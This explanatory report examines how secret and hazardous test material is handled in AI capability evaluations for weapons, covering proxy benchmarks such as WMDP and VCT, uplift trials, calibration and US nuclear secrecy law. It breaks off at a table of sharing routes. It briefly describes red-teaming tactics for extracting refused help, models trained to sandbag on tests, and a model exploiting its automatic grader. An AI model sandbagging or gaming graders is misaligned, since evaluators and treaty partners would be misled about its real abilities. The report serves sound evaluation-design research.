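# Secret and hazardous test material in international AI capability evaluations

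## Why tests of weapons-related AI ability contain secrets

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, as opposed to how it usually behaves. AI companies and government institutes run such tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Some test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or break into computer networks. To find out whether a model has dangerous knowledge, testers usually have to write some of that knowledge down or hire people who have it. They then have to keep the test material away from anyone who might misuse it.

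Within one country, protecting secret test material is mostly a matter of secure storage and security clearances. It gets harder when several states want a common rule for AI models that can help with weapons, because they all need to trust the test results, and the most informative tests may be ones that only one government can see.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

Evaluators work in three main ways. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists them for biology.

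A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Software usually marks the responses, and any model can be given the same questions, so scores are comparable between models and over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* includes this comparability in its definition.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and try to get harmful help from it. They might rephrase a request that the model refused, or split a task into innocent-looking steps. There may be no answer key, because the experts use their own secret knowledge to recognise dangerous answers, but by the end the transcripts contain secrets too.

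An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Some participants use the model, others use ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. A model that does well on a benchmark by reciting textbook material may provide almost no uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful uplift should be a core safety measure and that the field relies too heavily on static benchmarks and red-teaming. The Forum is co-funding a large uplift study in real laboratories, which its announcement *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes as a test of whether AI helps non-experts carry out expert-level biological tasks.

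It is not obvious which of the three an international rule should use. An uplift study comes closest to measuring what governments fear, but it needs many participants and probably months of work, so it is unlikely to be repeated for every new model. A benchmark is quick to repeat but measures that danger less directly. NTI (2026), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that different designs support different conclusions (about a model's ability, its safeguards, or human uplift) and that none of them measures biological risk directly. If an agreement covers models "capable of helping" with a weapon but does not name the kind of test, its threshold is undefined.

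### One test question, taken apart

A benchmark's test material consists of the questions, the answer key, the grading guide, the pass mark and the threat information behind them. As a harmless example of what each part contains, suppose that a government regards good croissants as a weapon and worries that AI models will teach amateurs to bake them.

| Part | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| Question | My croissants leak butter in the oven and come out bready. I chilled the dough between folds and let the shaped pieces rise at 34 °C. What went wrong? |
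| Answer key | The rise was too warm, and the butter melted out of the layers before baking. Let the pieces rise for longer at about 25 °C. |
| Grading guide | One point for blaming the rise, one for the melted butter, one for any temperature from 24 to 27 °C. Nothing for advice to add flour. |
| Pass mark | A model counts as dangerous if it earns full points on 60 of 100 such questions. Amateurs with a cookbook manage 35. |
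| Threat information | An informant reports that one group of amateurs has been failing at exactly this step since spring. |
| Model output | A 300-word reply with the right diagnosis, plus a trick for keeping butter cold that the answer key lacks. |

Even without the answer, a rival can learn from the question that amateurs fail at the rise and that temperature is a factor. A rival with a hundred such questions would have a fairly good idea of which steps the government thinks are hard.

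The answer key is the obvious hazard. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), which proposes publishing tests with scrambled answers, observes that a conventional benchmark on bioterrorism would amount to a public "FAQ" on the subject, because it pairs questions with their correct answers. Multiple-choice tests are hazardous even without the key, though less so, because four options considerably narrow the search for the right answer.

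A grading guide can be more useful than the answer key, because it gives the tolerances (24 to 27 °C will do) and shows which mistakes are harmless. Developers can also train a model against it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a numerical measure of a dangerous ability could guide an actor who is trying to build a system with that ability. The paper raises a related worry about elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Its example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved language models' results on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their products. A state that shares its full testing procedure also reveals its elicitation methods.

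A test's threshold score is sensitive even though it contains no weapons knowledge. A rival can learn from it how much weapons-related help the government will tolerate from a model, and a developer who knows it can aim to score just below it.

An intelligence service would fight hardest to keep the threat information secret, since the detail about spring could lead the bakers to the informant. Removing the report from the file may not be enough. If thirty of the hundred questions concern the rise, a careful reader will wonder why, especially one from the group that has been failing at it.

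Nobody can vet a model's output in advance, because it does not exist until the test runs. The reply in the table, for example, contains a trick that was not in anyone's files. A reply that scored three out of three is also effectively an answer key. A transcript can also show how to get harmful help from a particular model, which is why the Frontier Model Forum puts specific model vulnerabilities, along with private datasets, in the most restricted of its three disclosure tiers. The middle tier, for "trusted networks", covers fully specified threat models and detailed methods. The public tier covers the research question, the general method, headline results and perhaps one sample question with the dangerous detail, such as the name of a virus, blacked out.

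That scheme reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies. Its trusted networks include "relevant government agencies", but it does not specify which countries' agencies, the most important question between states.

### Classified material and hazardous unclassified material

Some test material is secret because a government has classified it to protect weapons secrets and intelligence sources. Laws govern who may see it. In the United States, nuclear weapons information in the category called Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, whoever produces it.

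Classified tests of AI models are already American policy. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, under a framework that the White House had finalised by early August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

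In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts the basic case for secrecy, which is that it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. But she objects that it shuts out too many other people. Participating companies will presumably learn their own scores, but smaller firms, academic researchers and journalists cannot find out what the threshold is or how consistently officials apply it. The order eases this slightly by letting agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It makes no provision for foreign governments, which leaves them with even less access than the groups Hickok lists.

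Hazardous unclassified material is information that no government has classified but that could help someone cause mass harm. Plenty of it is in journals or known to working scientists. Collecting it adds to the hazard, because an expert who selects a thousand relevant points, checks them and attaches correct answers saves a would-be attacker that work. One framework that the Frontier Model Forum funded contains about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and when the Forum announced it, the dataset was still waiting for an information hazard review (a check on whether publication would itself do harm). The holder of such material may well be a company or a university, whose staff have no classification markings to guide them and have to use their own judgement, within any export controls that apply.

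States withhold hazardous unclassified material because anyone could misuse it. Nuclear powers hide warhead designs from each other, but two countries with advanced biology industries probably both know most of what a hazardous biology benchmark contains, and neither loses much if the other reads it. Their shared worry is a leak to a third party. Rival states should therefore be able to work together more on hazardous unclassified questions than on classified ones, at least if they are at a similar technical level and the material is kept secure. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an international body with staff from a hundred countries.

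Real tests will often mix the two. The croissant question drew on ordinary baking knowledge, but an informant supplied the reason for asking it.

### The developer's secret

The developer also has a secret to protect, the model's weights. These are the long list of numbers that training produces, and for most purposes they are the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals.

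*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting stand-off between evaluators and developers. An evaluator can send questions through the developer's ordinary online service, but the developer receives them as readable text. Contracts and promises to keep no logs reduce the risk without removing it, and the evaluator has to take them on trust. Accidental leaks are fairly common. A 2024 study by Xu and others, cited in the paper, found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could instead ask for the weights and run the test on its own computers, but developers mostly refuse because the weights represent an enormous investment and may have dangerous uses. Some evaluators get direct access for specialised work, typically people with close ties to the company. But Trask and colleagues know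 of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of frontier weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

Leaked questions raise scores in ordinary AI research, but under an agreement on dangerous models, developers have a reason to want low scores, which keep a model outside the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a particularly important reason for hiding tests from developers, who could otherwise train a model to underperform on the specific tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. The model might still have the dangerous ability after such training. A falsely reassuring result is worse for a treaty than an inflated score, because it is the result everyone was hoping for.

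Moving a model's weights across a border is just as awkward. A government that lets its company's model go to a rival's laboratory gives the rival the model and any weapons-related ability the evaluators were looking for. The more dangerous that ability turns out to be, the worse the decision to send the model. If the developer has published the weights, this half of the problem disappears, because any state can test the model in its own facilities. For models with unpublished weights, one technical answer is double-blind evaluation, in which the model owner does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the weights.

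### What an agreement would need from the test

Governments are a long way from an agreement of this kind. On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington expected to exchange best practices with China on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, the AI outcome Bessent announced was about keeping humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention testing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. There is some contact below the government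 level, where NTI and Concordia AI convene a working group of biology evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, though NTI describes technical exchange among many evaluators in these places as limited.

Suppose two states signed a croissant agreement with a threshold score of 60. The first state has the better test, keeps it secret, and announces that its own leading model scored 52. The second state cannot tell whether the questions were hard, whether officials chose 60 before or after they saw the score, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, or whether the tested model is the one that the first state's companies actually use. A week later, the first state announces that the second state's model scored 71. The same doubts apply, and the second state now has a strong motive to press them. The first state may have been honest about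 both scores, but it cannot show this without revealing the test.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts think evaluators should be more transparent than usual when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to be able to check that the search was thorough. This view bears on the score of 52. In an agreement, "our model is below the threshold" will be the most common claim, and the states best equipped to make it will often have the most to keep secret.

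Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation a harder area for cooperation between rivals than verification methods or shared protocols, partly for these reasons, though they do not advise states to avoid it. They suggest concentrating on subjects that reveal nothing sensitive, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. That seems a sensible way for evaluators to get used to each other, but it is not enough for an agreement about weapons, which would have to cover the sensitive subjects.

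Someone who has to produce a result that other states will accept, or to judge a result that another state offers, therefore has a series of jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the test material, and decide how far a proxy test (safer questions whose scores are meant to predict performance on the dangerous ones) can replace the real thing.
2. Check what secrecy and export law allows. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if nobody leaves the country.
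3. Run the test inside one government, with people and machines that may lawfully hold the material.
4. Decide which parts of the material and the result go to allies, and which to rivals.
5. Choose the foreign evaluators and clear them.
6. Learn from inspectors who have met similar problems with chemical weapons and nuclear warheads.
7. Prove to people who cannot see the test that its authors fixed it in advance and scored it fairly.
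8. Run the secret test on a model whose weights are secret as well.
9. Find out whether states with no weapons secrets of their own can accept the outcome.
10. Where the tests cannot be shared at all, fall back on training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making a model, which an inspector can estimate without asking a single question about weapons.

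## Choosing between open and secret test questions

A state that wants others to accept its test results should first check whether the test needs secret questions, because every secret will cause trouble later. Only one of the two main reasons for keeping questions secret depends on the questions being dangerous.

The more familiar reason is that public questions leak into training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this can make a model look more capable than it is. The usual remedy is to use unpublished questions. The company Reflection tested its open-weight model Beam on 50 hacking challenges that the security firm Irregular has never released. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) argues that this rules out memorised solutions.

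But the questions only need to be unpublished, not dangerous. A hundred new, unpublished questions about brioche would solve the leakage problem, and the government could show them to a foreign inspector without revealing anything about croissants.

The other reason is that only someone who knows how the weapon works can mark the answers. A model with partial knowledge of a subject can write as fluently as one with thorough knowledge, so its wrong answers can look plausible. Most people with this expertise in nuclear weapons work for governments, which is why Anthropic brought in the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its Claude models.

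How much this matters depends on the weapon. Hacking challenges need almost no human marking, because the model has to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, and software checks whether the string is right. If a government classifies a cyber test, as the United States is doing under Executive Order 14409, it is presumably protecting something else, such as its knowledge of particular software flaws. Biology tests need expert markers, but many of these experts work in universities and hold no classified information. The case for classified questions is strongest for nuclear weapons.

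### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and disputes the case even in the nuclear field. Anthropic and the nuclear agency had built a classifier, a program meant to distinguish dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary coursework. Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, asked whether the plan would work. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf regards the promise behind it as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect.

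She criticized the classifier, but her argument applies equally to tests. If the model holds no secrets, a secret test will find none, and the government will have loaded classified questions onto a computer for no benefit.

The usual reply is that a model might combine public facts into something sensitive, as people have done. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information alone. According to Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. The episode shows that a government may treat a collection of public facts as a secret. It doesn't prove that the design would have worked, let alone that a language model could produce one.

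Khlaaf's objection holds for secrets that are records, such as the exact readings from an unpublished experiment. Nobody can deduce these, so there is little point in testing a model on them. Her objection is weaker for secrets that are conclusions, because a capable reader can sometimes reach those from published papers. Her premise that training data contains no secrets also needs checking, since developers collect far more text than they can read, and a company without security clearances would not recognise a leaked nuclear secret. Her objection is therefore a good reason to ask a model to reason from public material instead of reciting hidden data, but people with secret knowledge still have to judge its answers.

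In biology the objection has much less force, since most of the hazardous material is in journals that models have probably read.

### Two proxy tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, was an early and widely used proxy test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might proceed. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads to the dangerous part, is closely related to it, or is a component of it. If the dangerous part were making croissants, the questions might cover how to make a plain yeast dough, how to make puff pastry, or the temperature at which butter melts.

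Experts flagged any question they thought revealed too much, and the team dropped it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then checked the set against US export controls.

This process left the team with 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, which they used to check the proxy. They tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on the public and withheld questions before and after "unlearning", a kind of training that tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Unlearning cut Zephyr's score on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Before and after unlearning, both models were about as accurate on the withheld questions as on the public ones.

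The experiment was the right one to run, but it was very small. It produced only four data points, from two models in two conditions, and both sets of questions came from the same writing process and had the same format. It also did not test whether the proxy could tell passing models from failing ones near the pass mark, which an agreement would need.

WMDP is now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, scored around 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Li and colleagues warned that a high score does not mean a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge in the right order. A low score is more informative because it suggests that the knowledge is missing, so WMDP was useful for clearing weak models. Leading models no longer get low scores unless someone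 has trained them to.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, is much harder. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built it from 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Many are about why an experiment has gone wrong, and some include images. The questions cover methods that could be used for medicine or weapons, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. In the standard format, a model must select all the correct statements from a list and no wrong ones, so guessing seldom helps. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

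In mid-2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. By November 2026 Beam had scored 52% on the text-only questions, which tied it for third place among 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. (The text-only questions are a subset, so the two 52s are not strictly comparable.)

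The VCT therefore still separates strong models from weak ones, but it is not much help in ranking the leaders. Scores can still rise above 52%, though nobody knows exactly how far, because some questions are so specialised that experts disagree about the answers. Where to set the pass mark is a bigger problem for a treaty. If negotiators had set it at the experts' average in 2025, o3 would already have scored nearly double that, and they probably could not use the test to decide which of today's leading models deserve more attention.

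Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. On SecureBio's test about especially worrying human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test, and there is no reason to think the questions it answered were a representative sample. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which has AI agents carry out tasks such as writing code for a laboratory robot, marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused half or more of the attempts. Refusals are also hard to count. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution.

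If a state scores refusals as wrong answers, a dangerous model can get a reassuringly low score. Anyone who later removes the refusals will have a model whose capabilities the test did not measure. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, and an agreement about capability needs the results without safeguards.

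### What the scores say about amateurs

The biggest doubt about these tests is whether they measure anything that matters in the real world. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, the research group Epoch AI examined eight developers' evidence about biological risk. Its review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, found that public question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models' scores were rapidly nearing the maximum on almost all of these sets. Epoch thought the VCT was considerably more informative than WMDP, whose questions it compared to a science quiz.

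The private tests had a different weakness, in that outsiders could not tell what they measured. In one of Anthropic's trials, people without the model scored 25%, and the company set its threshold for serious concern at a fivefold improvement, which would be 125%. There may be a sensible explanation, such as a scale that went above 100, but the published account did not give one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes a similar complaint about a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, described so briefly that readers could not interpret the score. It suggests publishing one example question, which would show outsiders what kind of test it is and leave the rest private.

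Epoch accepted that some of this vagueness protects dangerous information but doubted that all of it does, since the range of possible scores reveals little about weapons. A state that classifies its test can just as easily use the classification to hide poor design, and its treaty partners will suspect this. They could reasonably insist on knowing the number of questions, the answer format and the scoring scale, even if everything else stays secret. The answer format matters because the same questions are harder for models when the test asks for all the correct answers instead of just one.

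Epoch also noted that existing evaluations barely covered physical requirements, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. It concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But it thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the evaluations could not rule out the danger either.

A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), addressed part of that gap. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that together imitate the production of a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They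 received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers, and were chosen partly for their scores on the VCT.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

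So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models when beginners use them, and weak evidence against a moderate one. Little can be inferred from it about later models or more practised users.

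Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

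A high score on a proxy test does not show that a model helps amateurs, but it can justify a closer look, perhaps with a secret test or a new trial. A low score is still fairly good evidence that the model is harmless, provided the model did not refuse to answer questions. An agreement that treated a high score as proof of danger would go beyond what the one large laboratory trial found.

### Calibrating a proxy

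A government can find out how well a proxy predicts its secret test by running both on the same models. Suppose the secret croissant test has a pass mark of 60, and the government wants to use public questions about puff pastry and brioche instead. It takes ten models, preferably ones with published weights, into a secure facility and tests them with their refusals removed. The figures below are invented.

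| Model | Public pastry test (%) | Secret croissant test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 22 |
| B | 38 | 35 |
| C | 45 | 30 |
| D | 52 | 41 |
| E | 58 | 63 |
| F | 66 | 48 |
| G | 71 | 55 |
| H | 77 | 68 |
| I | 84 | 72 |
| J | 88 | 81 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. Even with a correlation this high, the public test can misclassify models. Suppose the government sets the public pass mark at 70. The public test then flags G, H, I and J, while the secret test shows that the dangerous models are E, H, I and J. The public test has missed one of the four dangerous models (E, 25%) and raised a false alarm about one of the six harmless ones (G, 17%).

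The correlation looks better than it should because the ten models differ so much. Any test about baking can distinguish model A from model J. Among the six strongest models, where the decisions are close, the correlation falls to 0.75. A treaty partner should therefore care more about the error rates at the pass mark than about the correlation, and should ask how many of the ten models scored near that mark.

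The government can miss fewer dangerous models if it accepts more false alarms. At a public pass mark of 55, the proxy catches all four dangerous models but also flags F and G, so the false alarms double to two in six. A low mark makes sense if a flagged model goes on to a secret test, because a false alarm then causes only some delay. The government would need to be more careful in setting a mark that triggers a ban.

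Ten models are also too few to establish with much confidence that a proxy is good, though a calibration that small can expose a bad one fairly quickly. One miss in four is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, using the standard 95% confidence interval. The proxy would have to catch 29 dangerous models in a row before the government could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. There may not be 29 such models, and those that exist often share training data or methods, so even 29 would provide less evidence than 29 independent trials.

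The government needs to publish only the correlation and the two error rates, with the number of models behind them. It should keep the table secret, because a list of published models that pass the croissant test would tell an amateur baker which one to download. Whether to name the ten models is a harder decision. Naming them would let anyone run the public test on them and work out roughly which ones the secret test flagged, but outsiders can't judge whether the government chose a fair sample without the names. Publishing the proxy's questions with a hashed answer key, a scrambled version that nobody can easily reverse, would hide its answers but would not solve this problem.

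Calibration also doesn't show whether the secret test is any good. If the croissant test is a list of questions, a proxy that perfectly predicts scores on it may still be a poor measure of who can bake.

### How a calibrated proxy fails

Saturation is the simplest failure. Once every new model scores 97% on the pastry test, the public scores no longer show which of them can make croissants, and the old correlation describes models that nobody uses any more. A test with a wide range of difficulty takes longer to saturate. Most models solved all or nearly all of Irregular's 14 easy hacking challenges, so the easy ones no longer distinguish between them. They solved between one and six of the 14 hard ones, and only one model solved the single challenge rated expert. Test designers can add harder questions as models improve, but each addition changes the test, so they have to recalibrate it.

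A developer can also train a model to score lower on the proxy. Researchers already do something like this with WMDP, for good reasons. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) judges unlearning methods by how far they reduce WMDP scores while leaving general knowledge intact. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a lower score doesn't show that the hazardous ability has completely gone. Li and colleagues' results are a little more encouraging, because accuracy on their 122 withheld questions fell along with the public score. But they trained on research papers instead of the test questions, so that the effect would carry over to other hazardous knowledge. A company that wants to stay outside a treaty could train its model to fail only the public questions. Li and colleagues also found that their method did not stop people from teaching the knowledge back to an open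 model.

Such training breaks the link that the calibration measured, but the published error rates will not change. The evaluator can help guard against this by holding back a fresh batch of harmless proxy questions and comparing the model's scores on the old and new batches. It can also randomly select some of the models that passed as harmless and give them the secret test. Keeping questions unpublished only partly solves the problem. In a simulation of 13 benchmarks, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that making all the questions private helped some benchmarks more than others and made matters worse on three.

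Even without cheating, models change in ways that can make a calibration out of date. When Reflection trained Beam to hold better conversations, it used an automatic judge as a proxy for human opinion and collected fresh human ratings every two weeks. With early versions of the model, people cared most about whether a reply covered everything. As the model improved, they cared more about whether it stayed on the point, so Reflection had to readjust the judge. The readjusted judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model in 56.5% of comparisons, against 56.3% with human raters. In an earlier training run, the model learned to exploit its automatic grader, and its scores on a separate evaluation rose and then collapsed.

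Reflection could recalibrate every fortnight because its raters were reading ordinary conversations. A government would have to bring each batch of new models into a secure facility and find cleared experts to mark the answers, so it will recalibrate much less often. It should recalibrate at least whenever a leading developer changes how it trains its models, or when public scores start to bunch near the top. It should also date the error rates it publishes, and other states should trust them less as they age.

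## Checking what secrecy and export law allows

Before any foreigner sees the test material, its author has to find out who may lawfully read each item. This depends on what the item contains and on the reader's nationality. American law matters most, because many of the leading AI developers are American and its rules are unusually strict, especially for nuclear weapons.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls nuclear information as Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and on the use of these materials to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

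Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is classified without any official deciding that it should be, whereas an ordinary military document needs such a decision. A professor who works out a warhead design on her own has therefore produced a government secret, perhaps without knowing it. Chemical, biological and cyber information has no equivalent category. The United States can classify a test in those fields, but only if an official decides to.

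The penalties depend on what the person intended or should have expected. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to give an advantage to any foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the data would have one of those effects. "Any foreign nation" includes friendly ones, which matters to a test author who plans to show questions to a British colleague.

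A lesser offence requires no harmful purpose. Under the U.S. Code, current and former government employees and contractors can be fined up to $12,500 for knowingly passing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, if they had reason to know that the data was Restricted Data and that the person was unauthorised. An AI company with a government contract probably counts as a contractor, so its testers may also risk a fine.

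### The Progressive case

Courts have seldom had to apply these rules to people outside government. The best-known case is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The journalist Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The government asked Judge Warren to block publication. The government accepted that some of the facts were public but argued that nobody had disclosed them together before.

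Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, and the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that they were not public. He also gave weight to the skill needed to assemble such facts, citing the scientist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he stopped it because it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get a bomb sooner, which AI evaluators would call uplift.

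In June, *The Progressive* unsuccessfully asked Warren to lift his injunction. Other newspapers then published the information, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine had asked an appeals court to rule on the injunction, but it had to tell its readers that fundamental questions remained unresolved.

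The case therefore settles little. One trial judge made a temporary order, no higher court ruled on whether he was right, and nobody faced a criminal charge. Other judges are free to disagree with him. But the case does show that a judge, and not only the government, may treat a collection of public facts as Restricted Data, and people who write AI test questions about weapons routinely collect public facts.

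### When a model writes the secret

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that if a model gives instructions for a nuclear weapon, its answer may well be Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. They see a high chance that the law would treat the answer as an unlawful disclosure.

They are more tentative about the model itself. If anyone can download the weights and extract the information, the weights, or at least the part that holds the information, might be secret as soon as training puts it there. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

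The wording of the Act supports the argument about answers, because its definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of authorship. It also gives some support to the argument about weights, since the offence covers any item "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. The listed items include a "model", though Congress presumably meant a physical model in 1954. The idea that only some of the weights might be secret is harder to apply, because researchers can rarely say with confidence which weights hold a particular fact.

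Intent is a bigger obstacle, because for the serious offences prosecutors must show that the accused meant to cause harm or had reason to expect it. A developer whose model surprises everyone seems to meet neither condition. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren more or less inferred "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. They add that developers have publicly warned that their models might soon help with nuclear weapons, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

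This is persuasive for a company that releases a model after watching it produce a weapon design, and much less so for one that tested carefully and found nothing. Warren was also deciding whether to delay an article's publication, whereas a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The test itself can supply the knowledge that the offence requires, because the transcript makes it harder for the company to say that it had no idea. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to run the test.

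The other objection is free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person produces with a language model. They think it probably does not protect the model's weights, which instruct a machine and do not carry ideas between people. They also examine proposals to classify AI research. A ban on publishing it would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

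If they are right, the Constitution gives the most protection to answers, which the Act covers most clearly, and the least to weights, which the Act covers less clearly. Courts may not resolve this soon. Prosecutions over leaked Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a trial can expose more of the secret. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom American authorities arrested in 2008 for passing Israel documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than a Restricted Data offense.

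Free speech protections are of little help to a test author because they mainly cover people who want to publish. A state's evaluators share material privately with named people who have usually promised to keep it secret.

Running a test may therefore create new secrets. In the earlier example, the model's reply contained a trick for keeping butter cold that was in nobody's files. If croissants were atomic weapons and the trick worked, it would be Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it. The company's log would then contain a nuclear secret, and the engineer who checked the log would have read it. So would the French baker looking over her shoulder, and deleting the log would not undo that disclosure.

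People without clearances may not recognize Restricted Data in a model's answer. The US Energy Department's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* helps readers spot unmarked material, but it cannot settle whether a passage is secret. The safest course is to run nuclear tests from the start in a facility that may hold Restricted Data, and to treat every answer as secret until a classification officer has read it. In 2024, the White House's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* told the Energy Department to build the infrastructure for this and called for classified and unclassified nuclear tests of AI models, including tests that use Restricted Data.

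### Lawful ways to share nuclear secrets

The U.S. Code forbids exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations except under section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act, which provides four routes for such exchanges.

| Route | Who may receive the data | Permitted purposes | Use for an AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144(a) | Another nation | Reactors, nuclear materials and other civilian work | None for weapons questions, because it excludes weapon design |
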